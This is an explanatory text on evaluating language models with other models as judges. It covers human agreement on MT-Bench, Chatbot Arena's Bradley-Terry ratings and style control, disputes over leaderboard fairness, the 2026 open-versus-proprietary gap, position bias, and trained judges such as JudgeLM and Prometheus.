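| Agreement | First turn, no ties | First turn, with ties | Second turn, no ties | Second turn, with ties |
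|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a human | 85% | 66% | 85% | 66% |
| Two humans | 81% | 63% | 82% | 67% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 33% | 50% | 33% |

The best-known figure, 85%, covers only the comparisons in which GPT-4 and the human both picked a winner, which in the first turn was 859 of 1,343. The two percentages together imply that on the other 484, where at least one of them called a tie, they agreed only about a third of the time. Two humans did no better on such pairs. So GPT-4 agreed with a person about as often as another person did, but neither GPT-4 nor a second person was much help in deciding when two answers are equally good.

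GPT-4 agreed with human raters 85% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 81% of the time, but this doesn't show that GPT-4 judges better than people do. A judge can also agree with raters more often by sharing the majority's preferences, including its mistakes. Suppose that each rater independently picks the majority's favourite 89.4% of the time. Two raters then agree when both side with the majority or both go against it, which happens in 0.894² + 0.106², or 81%, of cases. A judge that always followed the majority would agree with a single rater 89.4% of the time. GPT-4's 85% falls between the two figures, as we would expect from a judge with the usual preferences and fewer personal quirks.

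The average also includes many easy pairs, such as GPT-4 against LLaMA. Among votes with a winner, agreement between GPT-4 and the humans approached 100% when one model was far stronger. It was about 70% when the two models had similar win rates, and these close comparisons are the ones people most want settled.

Zheng and colleagues also showed raters GPT-4's explanation when their choice differed from its verdict. The raters called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 can help people judge better. The explanations may have helped raters who had missed an error, but they could also have persuaded raters who had been right, simply by being fluent. The experiment had no independent answer key to distinguish these cases.

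### From anonymous votes to ratings

MT-Bench has a fixed set of 80 questions, which developers can study and train for. On Chatbot Arena, which the same group opened in 2023, visitors ask whatever they like and vote on two models' answers. The site names the models only after the vote, so a company's reputation can't influence the choice. It gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month. In a sample of 3,000, GPT-4's verdicts matched the visitors' 87% of the time excluding ties and 64% including them, close to the results with the graduate students.

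Turning such votes into a ranking takes some statistics, because no two models face the same questions or the same opponents. A model that wins 70% of its votes against weak rivals may be worse than one that wins 50% against strong ones. The Arena began with Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, which change a little after every game and so depend on the order in which the games happen. In December 2023 it switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which considers all the votes at once. Each model has a rating R, and the probability that A beats B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

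P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose A wins 640 of 1,000 votes against B. The odds are 640 to 360, or 1.78 to 1, which corresponds to a rating gap of 400 · log₁₀(1.78), or 100 points. If B wins 750 of 1,000 votes against C, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is 191 points. Adding the gaps puts A 291 points ahead of C, so the model predicts that A has an 84% chance of beating C, even though nobody has compared the two yet.

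If visitors later compare A with C and A wins only 78% of the votes, no set of ratings fits all three results. The software picks the ratings that make the votes as a whole most probable, that is, those that maximise

Σ log P(winner beats loser)

over every vote, with a tie usually counted as half a win for each side. The ratings of A, B and C all shift slightly to accommodate the misfit. Such misfits can be genuine. A might be excellent at code and poor at poetry, and C the reverse, and a single number per model has no room for that.

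Ratings also have a margin of error. With 1,000 votes, A's true share against B could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 67%, or a gap of 78 to 123 points. Two models a few points apart are effectively tied unless they have many thousands of votes.

A rating has no true zero either, because adding the same amount to every rating changes nothing in the formula. A model at 1,080 has 90% of the rating of a model at 1,200, but if both ratings rise by 1,000, it has 95%. It wins a third of its votes against the other model in both cases, so the win rate is the figure worth quoting.

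### Style, length and what voters reward

Arena voters may reward answers that merely look thorough, as the crowd workers in the imitation study did. A developer who wants a higher rating could train a model to write longer answers with more headings and bullet points, without making it more accurate.

The Arena's researchers responded in August 2024 with a method they call style control. They added terms for style to the Bradley-Terry model. In a simplified version with length as the only style feature, the log-odds that A wins become

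log-odds = β_A − β_B + γ · d

where the β values are the models' strengths, d is the standardised difference in length between the two answers, and γ is the weight of length, which the software estimates from the votes along with the strengths. The full version also counts headings, lists and bold text. Length turned out to matter most by a wide margin, with a weight of about 0.25, while each of the others had a weight of about 0.03 or less.

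The value 0.25 means that if two models are equally strong and one writes an answer longer by one standard deviation, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 56%, an advantage of about 43 rating points. Subtracting this effect lowered some small models in the ranking, including GPT-4o mini, and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. The Arena later made the adjusted ranking its default.

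As its developers acknowledged, the correction can show that longer answers win more often, but not why. Some answers are longer because they contain more of what the visitor needed, and the adjustment discounts those too. It also covers only the features that were measured, so the effects of flattery, a confident tone and a cheerful manner remain in the adjusted rating. The adjusted rating is therefore useful as a second measure, and a large difference between it and the raw rating is a reason to read the answers themselves.

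### The Leaderboard Illusion

In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Arena was unfair, mainly because a few large companies could privately test many unreleased variants and publish only the best one. They counted 27 such variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release.

Picking the best of many noisy measurements inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose 27 identical models each get a rating that scatters around the true value with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high. A university group that enters only one model doesn't benefit from this inflation.

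Singh and colleagues also objected that Arena data was shared unevenly. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. The Arena showed proprietary models to visitors more often and retired them less often. To test whether access to such data helps, they trained a model on mixtures with a growing share of Arena conversations. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts taken from the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

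The Arena's operators replied that their policy on testing unreleased models was public and that any developer could use it. They said a published rating belongs to the released model, which keeps collecting votes, so the effect of a lucky start soon fades. They disputed how Singh and colleagues counted open models. They also pointed out that a language model grades ArenaHard, so the doubled win rate is weak evidence about human votes.

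The point about fresh votes is correct about luck, but private testing also lets a company find the variant that best suits visitors' taste, and that variant will keep winning however many new votes are cast. Whether this counts as distortion depends on what the rating is for. It accurately measures what Arena visitors like, but readers who take it for general ability will overestimate the company that tested most. The reply about ArenaHard doesn't change the fact that the shares of data are unequal.

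That spring, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation in the Arena, and it took second place. The version with downloadable weights ranked 32nd when the Arena added it. The second-place result therefore didn't show how close open models had come to proprietary ones, because the version that earned it wasn't open.

### The gap in 2026

Researchers now usually combine many benchmarks into an index and measure the gap between open-weight and proprietary models in time. They look up when a proprietary model first reached the best open-weight model's score. This avoids the problem with the 90% claim because it requires only the order of the scores, not the true zero that a percentage needs.

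*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate of the gap between open-weight and proprietary models, using the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. The company's better-known Intelligence Index is less suited to comparisons over several years because its set of tests changes between versions. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, and the best proprietary model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier, so the gap was 31 points, or about three months. It would be as uninformative now as it was in 2023 to divide the scores and say that Kimi has 92% of Claude's quality, which is the same figure as Vicuna's.

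The lag was only 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. It then grew by 29 days because no better open model came out in that time. Any such figure needs a date because it rises by a day each day and drops when a strong open model appears. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its own, and the American model Amazon Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December 2026.

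Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, smooths out this sawtooth by averaging over time. Its Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, and the difference in score averaged 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a lag of three months and a difference of about 7 points for the period since January 2023.

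By the "not significantly better" standard, an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the resampled versions of the data, which is generous. If its estimated score must be higher, the lag grows from four months to six. The 8-point gap suggests a similar lag. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, and at that pace a gain of 8 points takes almost seven months.

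That estimate from May is Epoch AI's latest for overall capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at 5 ECI points on 1 September, or a little over four months at the same pace. Mozilla also analysed measurements by the evaluator METR of how long a software task models can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. By that measure, the open models were about 4.4 months behind, which means that the best proprietary models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long.

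Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the proprietary model Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 ECI points in November, five above the previous best and above the trend for reasoning models. Moonshot has also released Kimi K3.1 Pro since September, so the gap measured then may have widened or narrowed.

Gaps in particular skills can be wider than the overall gap. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's index of hacking and security skills, matched the scores proprietary models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

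| Measure | Date or period | Open models behind by |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, average | January 2023 – October 2025 | 3 months, 7 points |
| ECI, average | January – May 2026 | 4 months, 8 points |
| ECI, one day | 1 September 2026 | 5 points |
| Furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cyber skills | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Progress Index, one day | 3 December 2026 | 93 days, 31 points |

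The overall figures may well be too low. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, and Epoch AI cites evidence that open models do worse on private ones, possibly because their developers tune harder. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on tests with public data and eight to ten months on tests with private data. Proprietary developers also hold back some of their strongest models, which neither Epoch AI nor Raschka can count because outsiders can't test them.

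The leading open model may be too large for someone to run as a judge on their own machine. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year, a longer lag than the three or four months between the leading open and closed models.

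## Vicuna-13B as a judge, before and after training on human votes

Each GPT-4 verdict costs money, and comparing many models takes thousands of verdicts. Zheng and colleagues therefore tested their own open chat model, Vicuna-13B, as a cheaper judge and reported the results in an appendix. With prompting alone, Vicuna was nearly useless as a judge. After further training on votes from Chatbot Arena, it matched GPT-4 on a test of position bias and came fairly close to GPT-4 in agreement with human voters.

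### The swap test

Zheng and colleagues measured position bias using pairs of answers so similar that little besides their order could decide the verdict. GPT-3.5 answered the first question of each of the 80 MT-Bench items twice, at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature sets how much chance enters into the choice of each token, and at zero the two answers would have been practically identical. Each judge then compared the two answers in both orders.

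The default prompt instructs the judge to give its verdict as a single letter in double square brackets and to ignore the answers' order, their length and the assistants' names. Zheng and colleagues tried three variants. "Rename" changes the assistants' names, "score" asks for two marks instead of a winner, and "short" leaves out the warnings and the explanation. In the table, the first four columns of figures are for the default prompt, and all figures are percentages of the 80 pairs.

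| Judge | Consistent | Favours first | Favours second | Unreadable | Consistent, "rename" | Consistent, "score" | Consistent, "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0 | 30.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 66.2 | 51.2 | 62.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2 | 50.0 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 51.2 | 55.0 | 38.8 |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8 | 75.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 56.2 | 20.0 | 22.5 |
| Vicuna-13B, prompted only | 15.0 | 53.8 | 8.8 | 22.5 | 16.2 | 11.2 | – |
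| Vicuna-13B, trained on votes | 65.0 | 27.5 | 7.5 | 0.0 | – | – | – |

Part of Claude-v1's bias was towards the name "Assistant A", since its consistency more than doubled when the names changed. Prompted Vicuna may have had a similar bias. With the names changed, it favoured the second answer in 40.0% of pairs and the first in 12.5%.

GPT-4 can give a plausible explanation for a biased verdict. When it compared answers by GPT-3.5 and Vicuna about business etiquette in Japan, it chose whichever answer came first, and both times it praised that answer for covering "a wider range of topics".

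The test is deliberately hard, because even people sometimes can't tell the two answers apart. When GPT-4 compared answers from different models, it was consistent on 73.8% of pairs for GPT-3.5 against Vicuna and 98.8% for GPT-3.5 against LLaMA. The figures are rough because there are only 80 pairs, so a measured 65% is compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 75%.

A judge can also be consistent by calling ties. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes pairs on which the same answer wins twice from pairs on which the judge calls a tie twice. A judge that called every pair a tie would score 100% on the 2023 test, and might often be right, since one model wrote both answers. Zheng and colleagues found that adding three sample judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%,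 but its agreement with humans stayed about the same.

### Counting conflicting verdicts as ties

The same swap is also the basis of Zheng and colleagues' remedy, which records a tie unless one answer wins in both orders.

Suppose a judge compares models X and Y on ten questions, seeing each pair of answers in both orders. It picks X's answer both times on four questions and Y's both times on two. On the other four, it picks whichever answer comes first.

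| Procedure | X wins | Ties | Y wins | X's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X always first | 8 | 0 | 2 | 80% |
| X always second | 4 | 0 | 6 | 40% |
| Both orders, conflicts as ties | 4 | 4 | 2 | 60% |

The 60% counts each tie as half a win, which is the convention in Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval according to *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026). Excluding ties would give X four wins out of six, or 67%, so a win rate after swapping is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were counted.

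Another option is to judge each pair once, in a random order. This takes half as many judgments, and over many questions X would again get about 60%, but any single verdict could still be due to the order. Zheng and colleagues call this the more aggressive approach and instead judge each pair twice, once in each order.

Changing the order of the answers can shift real win rates as much as those in the example. Wang and colleagues, who found that such a change led ChatGPT to prefer Vicuna's answers to its own, also had GPT-4 compare the two models on the 80 questions from Vicuna's announcement. Vicuna won 51.3% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second, and 37 of the 80 pairs got conflicting verdicts.

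Wang and colleagues prefer to average the scores from both orders, but their results suggest that balancing the order improves accuracy only slightly. With six scores per answer and a random order, GPT-4 matched the majority of three human raters on 60.9% of questions. With three scores in each order, at the same cost, it matched them on 62.5%, or about one more question out of 80. Individual raters matched that majority 71.7% of the time on average.

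*JudgeLM* (2023) objects that the tie rule requires twice as much judging without making the judge any more reliable. The rule keeps a judge from awarding a win because of answer order, but it can't recover the verdict an unbiased judge would have reached. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) distinguish three kinds of tie in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, a study of prompts that tell a judge to ignore citations, and the distinction applies here too. A tie is correct when the two answers are equivalent and reasonable when people are also undecided, but it loses information when people see a clear difference. When verdicts conflict after a swap, the resulting tie can be any of these. The judge's stated confidence won't help tell them apart, because in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), a study of search results, models were more than 95% confident in both contradictory verdicts on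 about three quarters of such pairs.

Other rules keep more of the information. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) codes each verdict from −2 for a clear loss to +2 for a clear win and combines the two orders, so a clear win and a narrow loss still add up to a win. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) uses the judge's token probabilities. If p and q are the probabilities of each verdict in the original and reversed order, the support for the answer that first appeared as A is

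r(A) ∝ min(p(A), q(B))

and the formulas for B and for a tie follow the same pattern. Suppose the judge gives A, B and tie probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first order and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the second. The first position wins both times, so the simple rule records a tie. The three minimums are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which become 50%, 33% and 17% after scaling, a slight preference for the answer that started as A.

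### Training Vicuna on votes

None of these rules could have made prompted Vicuna a reliable judge. Under the default prompt, it was consistent on 12 of the 80 pairs, chose by position on 50 and gave unreadable output on 18. Counting conflicts as ties would have turned most of its readable verdicts into ties and pulled every model's win rate towards 50%. Some small open models still had this problem two years later. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Llama3-8B-Instruct gave conflicting verdicts on 76.2% of pairs when the answers were swapped.

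A person could understand much of the output that the program could not read. Vicuna would write something like "Answer A is better than answer B" but leave out the bracketed letter that the program needed. Unreadable output was most common under the "score" prompt, at 78.8% of pairs.

Zheng and colleagues sampled 22,000 single-turn votes from the Arena, covering 15 models or model families. They used 20,000 for training and 2,000 to choose the training settings. They also changed Vicuna's task, so that it read the default prompt with the two answers filled in and chose one of three classes instead of generating text: A, B or tie. The tie class included votes that both answers were bad. They trained the model in three passes through the votes to raise the probability it gave to the voter's choice.

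After training, the judge was consistent on 65.0% of the swap-test pairs, up from 15.0% under the default prompt, and every output was readable. Zheng and colleagues give the starting figure as 16.2%, which comes from the "rename" prompt. The trained judge still favoured the first answer more often than the second (22 pairs versus 6).

They then compared its verdicts with a separate sample of 3,000 Arena votes, the one they had used for the proprietary judges.

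| Judge | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% |
| Vicuna-13B, trained on votes | 56.8% | 85.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% |
| Claude-v1 | 53% | 84% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |

The appendix gives GPT-4's agreement with human votes as 66% when ties count, the same as its MT-Bench result, but the main table for the Arena votes has 64%. On this measure, the trained Vicuna was well behind GPT-4 by either figure and slightly ahead of GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1.

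The column without ties makes the judges look more alike than they are, because it covers a different set of votes for each judge. It covers 63% of the votes for GPT-4 and only 51% for GPT-3.5. Zheng and colleagues don't give the share for Vicuna, but its two results imply that it was at most 66% (0.568 / 0.855), so either Vicuna or the voter called a tie on at least a third of the votes.

### What the format fixed and what the votes taught

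The new format alone eliminated unreadable output, because a classifier with three outputs can't produce anything else. This part of the improvement didn't require human votes. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) gets usable verdicts from ordinary open chat models by limiting the output to one token, A or B, and reading its probability.

Readable output alone can't explain the rise in consistency. Even if all 18 unreadable pairs had become consistent, Vicuna would have been consistent on only 30 of 80 pairs (37.5%). It was consistent on 52, so at least 22 of the 50 pairs on which it had followed position must have become consistent. Training on votes is the likely cause. If the Arena places the two models at random, position doesn't predict which answer a visitor will prefer, so a judge that relies on it does worse in training.

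But Zheng and colleagues changed the format and the training data at the same time. They did not train a version of Vicuna to write its verdicts, and they do not report how often the prompted version agreed with voters, so there is no accuracy figure from before training. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024), Huang, Qu and colleagues made part of this comparison. They trained the 7-billion-weight Vicuna on four existing collections of judgments, once to write the verdict and once with a classification layer. The written verdicts were 82.4% accurate on one test set and the classifier's were 82.2% accurate. On a second set the figures were 72.4% and 70.9%, and the differences on the other two sets were also small. The output format therefore seems to matter little for accuracy when a model is trained on the same judgments.

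### What the trained judge lost

Zheng and colleagues count explanations among the main advantages of using a language model as a judge. The trained Vicuna gives only three probabilities, so a user who disagrees with its verdict has no explanation to examine.

The criteria are also much harder to change. The prompt still mentions helpfulness, accuracy and creativity, but it was the same in every training example, so training did not push the model to learn what those words contribute. Zheng and colleagues didn't try other criteria. Huang and colleagues tried them on two other trained judges, which scored about the same whether the prompt asked about a specific quality, such as factual accuracy, or kept its original wording. A user who wants a judge with different standards would probably have to collect new votes and train again.

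### What the test leaves open

The training and test votes came from the Arena in the same period. The Arena had about 30,000 votes at the time, and Zheng and colleagues don't say whether they kept the 3,000 test votes out of the training sample. If they drew the two samples independently, about two thirds of the test votes were also training examples, and the 56.8% and 85.5% figures are too high. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the Arena, avoided this overlap in a later contest by releasing 55,000 conversations with votes for training and scoring entries on 25,000 hidden ones, although both sets came from the Arena.

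Although the two sets contain separate votes, the same few models wrote the answers in both. A judge could do well by learning to recognise GPT-4's style and prefer it to that of weaker models such as Dolly, without checking whether an answer is right. The swap test rules out this shortcut because GPT-3.5 wrote both answers, but that test has no human labels to show which verdicts are correct.

The judge may also have learned the voters' bias toward longer answers. Zheng and colleagues tested for this bias by padding the lists in 23 answers with reworded copies of their own items. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. The researchers report no result for Vicuna.

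A judge trained in 2023 would also have to grade answers from much stronger models today. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three open models on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On competition maths, accuracy fell for every model and training method. Training on the newer answers recovered up to 7.6 percentage points. Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions they had not seen in training. These questions had known correct answers, so the drop for a judge of open-ended chat could be larger or smaller.

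## JudgeLM, Prometheus and other trained judges

Collecting votes from people is slow, so many developers of open judges have used training labels from GPT-4 instead. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's output. The resulting judges match GPT-4 closely on questions like those in their training data, but it is less clear how well this carries over to other questions.

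### JudgeLM

*JudgeLM* describes a direct version of this recipe. Its developers started from Vicuna models with 7, 13 and 33 billion weights. They took 105,000 questions from four public collections, including ShareGPT, gathered answers from 11 open models, and drew two answers at random for each question. GPT-4 scored both answers and explained its scores. The developers used 100,000 questions for training and kept 5,000 for testing. They spent about $4,000 on GPT-4's labels, or roughly four cents per training question. They restrict the dataset to academic use because OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to build competing models.

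JudgeLM writes its two scores before its explanation, so a user can stop it after the scores. On eight A100 GPUs, the smallest version judges 5,000 pairs in 3 minutes this way, compared with 50 minutes with explanations. But a model generates text in order, so an explanation that follows the scores can't have influenced them. Putting the explanation first barely changed agreement with GPT-4 (75.5%, compared with 75.9% with the scores first).

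The developers treated three weaknesses, which they call position, knowledge and format bias.

To counter position bias, JudgeLM adds a copy of each training example with the two answers and their scores swapped, so that position no longer predicts the score. If GPT-4 gave the first answer a 9 and the second a 6, the copy shows them in the opposite order with a 6 and a 9.

**Knowledge bias.** A judge can't grade an answer about a fact it doesn't know, though this is strictly an error, not a bias. JudgeLM added reference answers to the prompts and had GPT-4 grade everything again. GPT-4's scores changed on most examples when a reference was included, so the original labels were not very stable.

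A judge trained without reference answers showed format bias, doing worse when the prompt included a reference than when it didn't. JudgeLM therefore leaves the reference out of randomly chosen training examples, so that the judge learns to work with or without one.

They tested each treatment on the 7-billion-weight version with only 3,500 training examples. All figures are percentages.

| Training examples | Reference in test prompt | Agreement with GPT-4 | Swap consistency |
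|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 75.9 | 73.5 |
| Plain plus swapped copies | No | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Plain | Yes | 73.1 | 67.8 |
| All with references | Yes | 80.2 | 81.2 |
| All with references | No | 75.7 | 73.4 |
| References dropped at random | No | 76.9 | 77.1 |
| References dropped at random | Yes | 80.4 | 81.2 |

The three treatments together had a less obvious effect with the full training set. The next table compares the plain and treated versions when the prompt has no reference.

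| Size | Agreement, plain | Agreement, treated | Consistency, plain | Consistency, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 83.7 | 81.1 | 82.6 | 83.6 |
| 13B | 85.9 | 84.3 | 83.0 | 85.0 |
| 33B | 90.1 | 89.0 | 87.9 | 91.4 |

The treated judges are more consistent but agree slightly less with GPT-4, which was consistent on 85.8% of these pairs. The headline claim of more than 90% agreement comes from the plain 33-billion-parameter version. Model size mattered more than the amount of training data, since the largest model reached 85.4% with 3,500 examples and the smallest reached 83.7% with 100,000.

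JudgeLM notes that its 90% agreement with its own teacher model exceeds the 82% agreement between humans on MT-Bench. This comparison means little because the 82% measures how often people agree with other people, and on different questions.

A better test uses 999 human-labelled questions collected for PandaLM, another judge. The 33-billion-weight JudgeLM agreed with people on 75.2% of them, and the smallest version on 65.1%. The developers report that JudgeLM beat GPT-4, but they took GPT-4's score of 66.5% from the earlier PandaLM paper. Huang and colleagues later measured 75.8% for a newer version of GPT-4, about the same as the best JudgeLM.

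### Prometheus and the user's own rubric

JudgeLM learned a general standard for good answers from GPT-4's judgments. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) wanted an open judge that would apply the user's own criteria, such as whether a reply is formal enough to send to one's boss. Prometheus reads the request, the answer to grade, a rubric describing each mark from 1 to 5, and a reference answer that deserves a 5. It then writes feedback followed by a mark.

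Nearly all of Prometheus's training data is synthetic. The researchers wrote 50 rubrics by hand and had GPT-4 expand them to 1,000. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 requests, and for each request it wrote five answers, one for each mark, along with feedback. The resulting 100,000 graded answers were split equally among the marks, so the judge could not do well in training by favouring one mark. The researchers then used this data to train the 7 and 13 billion weight versions of Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta.

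GPT-4 was not grading existing answers here. It received a mark and wrote an answer meant to deserve it, so the label records an intention. To see how far GPT-4's own grading matches those intentions, the researchers used Pearson correlation, their main measure throughout:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the two raters' marks for answer i, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. The correlation is 1 when the marks rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. It ignores differences in overall severity, so if people give four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1 even though the marks differ on every answer.

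GPT-4's marks had a correlation of only 0.74 with its target marks. Prometheus reached 0.86 on the same test, even with new rubrics, because it had trained on many examples of the same kind. On two outside tests, Vicuna's 80 questions and MT-Bench, its correlation with GPT-4's marks was about 0.47. GPT-4's repeated marks on both tests had a correlation above 0.9 with its original ones. Kim and colleagues suspect that Prometheus did worse on the outside tests because their requests are short, while those in its training data are long and detailed.

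Prometheus's best-known result is a correlation of 0.897 with human marks, against 0.882 for GPT-4. It comes from 45 answers, none of them about maths or code. With so few answers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.82 to 0.94, so the test doesn't show which judge is better. The human raters also preferred Prometheus's written feedback to GPT-4's in 58.6% of comparisons. When they rejected Prometheus's feedback, they mostly found it too critical, whereas they often found GPT-4's too vague.

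The rubric and the reference answer both helped. In tests with the smaller model, removing the rubric from training lowered the correlation on Vicuna's questions from 0.46 to 0.36, and removing the reference answer lowered it to 0.35. A user who wants the better results therefore has to supply a good reference answer for every question.

### Merging two judges into one

Prometheus could only give marks. To add pairwise comparisons in its successor, *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) paired up the five existing answers to each request, giving ten pairs per request and 200,000 in all. The old marks determined the winner of each pair, and GPT-4 wrote new feedback comparing the two answers.

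The obvious next step is to train one model on both datasets. The researchers instead trained two copies of the same base model, one to score and one to compare, and combined their weights. In the simplest version, each weight of the final model is an average:

θ = α · θ(scoring) + (1 − α) · θ(comparing)

When α is 0.5, a weight that is 0.30 in the scoring model and 0.50 in the comparing model becomes 0.40 in the merged model. The released models use a variant that first discards a random subset of the changes made in training and scales up the rest.

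The table gives the average results for the larger version, which starts from the open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B. The standard is GPT-4 in the scoring column and people in the comparison column.

| Training | Scoring: correlation with GPT-4 | Comparing: agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 0.541 | 74.6% |
| Scoring data only | 0.625 | 64.4% |
| Comparison data only | – | 75.4% |
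| Both datasets together | 0.595 | 75.3% |
| Merged weights | 0.670 | 79.2% |

Training the model to score made it ten points worse at comparing than it was without training. Merging avoided this and gave the best result in both columns. Kim and colleagues can't fully explain why. Merging two judges trained on the same format brought no improvement, which rules out the idea that averaging any two models helps. Their best guess is that the two tasks are similar enough to combine but different enough to interfere with each other when one model learns both at once.

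The larger Prometheus 2 model's marks correlated at 0.90 with the intended marks on its own test set. On FLASK, an outside set of 2,000 answers, they correlated at 0.66 with GPT-4's marks and 0.56 with people's. The correlation with people's marks was 0.68 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for the first Prometheus, so Prometheus 2 closed about half the gap between them. It can only give marks from 1 to 5 or choose between two answers, and it can't declare a tie.

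### PandaLM and Auto-J

Two other judges from 2023 appear in most comparisons. *PandaLM* (2023) describes a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to compare two answers, give a short reason and write its own reference answer. Its criteria include correctness, clarity, conciseness and formality. According to Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 labelled its training data and people labelled its test set. Auto-J, which has 13 billion parameters, can compare two answers or score a single answer with a written critique. *Self-Judge* (2024) calls Auto-J a distillation of GPT-4, while Huang and colleagues list its labels as human. Both descriptions may be partly right, because *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes its data as public preference datasets with GPT-4's judgments added.

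### Testing the judges on each other's data

The developers of these judges had mostly tested them on data much like their training data. Huang and colleagues ran the released version of each of the four judges on the others' test sets, changing the prompts as little as possible. The first three columns give the percentage of correct verdicts, and the last gives the correlation with the intended marks under new rubrics.

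| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.38 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.39 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.59 |
| Prometheus-13B, comparing | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | – |
| Prometheus-13B, marking each answer | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | 0.87 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.74 |

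Performance fell most when the evaluation format changed. Prometheus, which was not trained to compare answers, did worse than random guessing among three options. JudgeLM and PandaLM did poorly at scoring single answers, which they were not trained to do. But the judges that compare answers did fairly well on one another's data. On PandaLM's own test, Auto-J beat PandaLM and JudgeLM came within a point of PandaLM's score. Calling these three judges overfitted to their own test sets therefore overstates the problem, though none of them matched GPT-4 on another judge's test.

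The four trained judges did worse on LLMBar, a benchmark built to catch judges that go by appearances. In its adversarial pairs, one answer does what the user asked and the other is more polished but doesn't. GPT-4 chose correctly on 64% to 77% of pairs, depending on the subset, while the trained judges scored between 17% and 47%. Random guessing would get about half right, so the polish was misleading them. On multi-turn MT-Bench conversations, the trained judges scored 49% to 55%, compared with 67% for GPT-4.

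The usual ways to improve a prompt didn't help either. Adding sample judgments lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68% to 41%. When prompted to reason before deciding, JudgeLM and PandaLM both kept answering in their old format.

Huang and colleagues conclude that training a chat model as a judge turns it into a classifier for one task that no longer follows instructions in general. To test this, they trained DeBERTa, a text classifier about twenty times smaller than the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, on the same four collections of judgments. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test and 72.3% on PandaLM's, about the same as the judges built on language models. It did badly only on Auto-J's test, where many examples were too long for it. On the Prometheus test, its ratings correlated at more than 0.95 with those of two Vicuna-based judges trained on the same data, but all three correlated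 at only about 0.63 with GPT-4's ratings.

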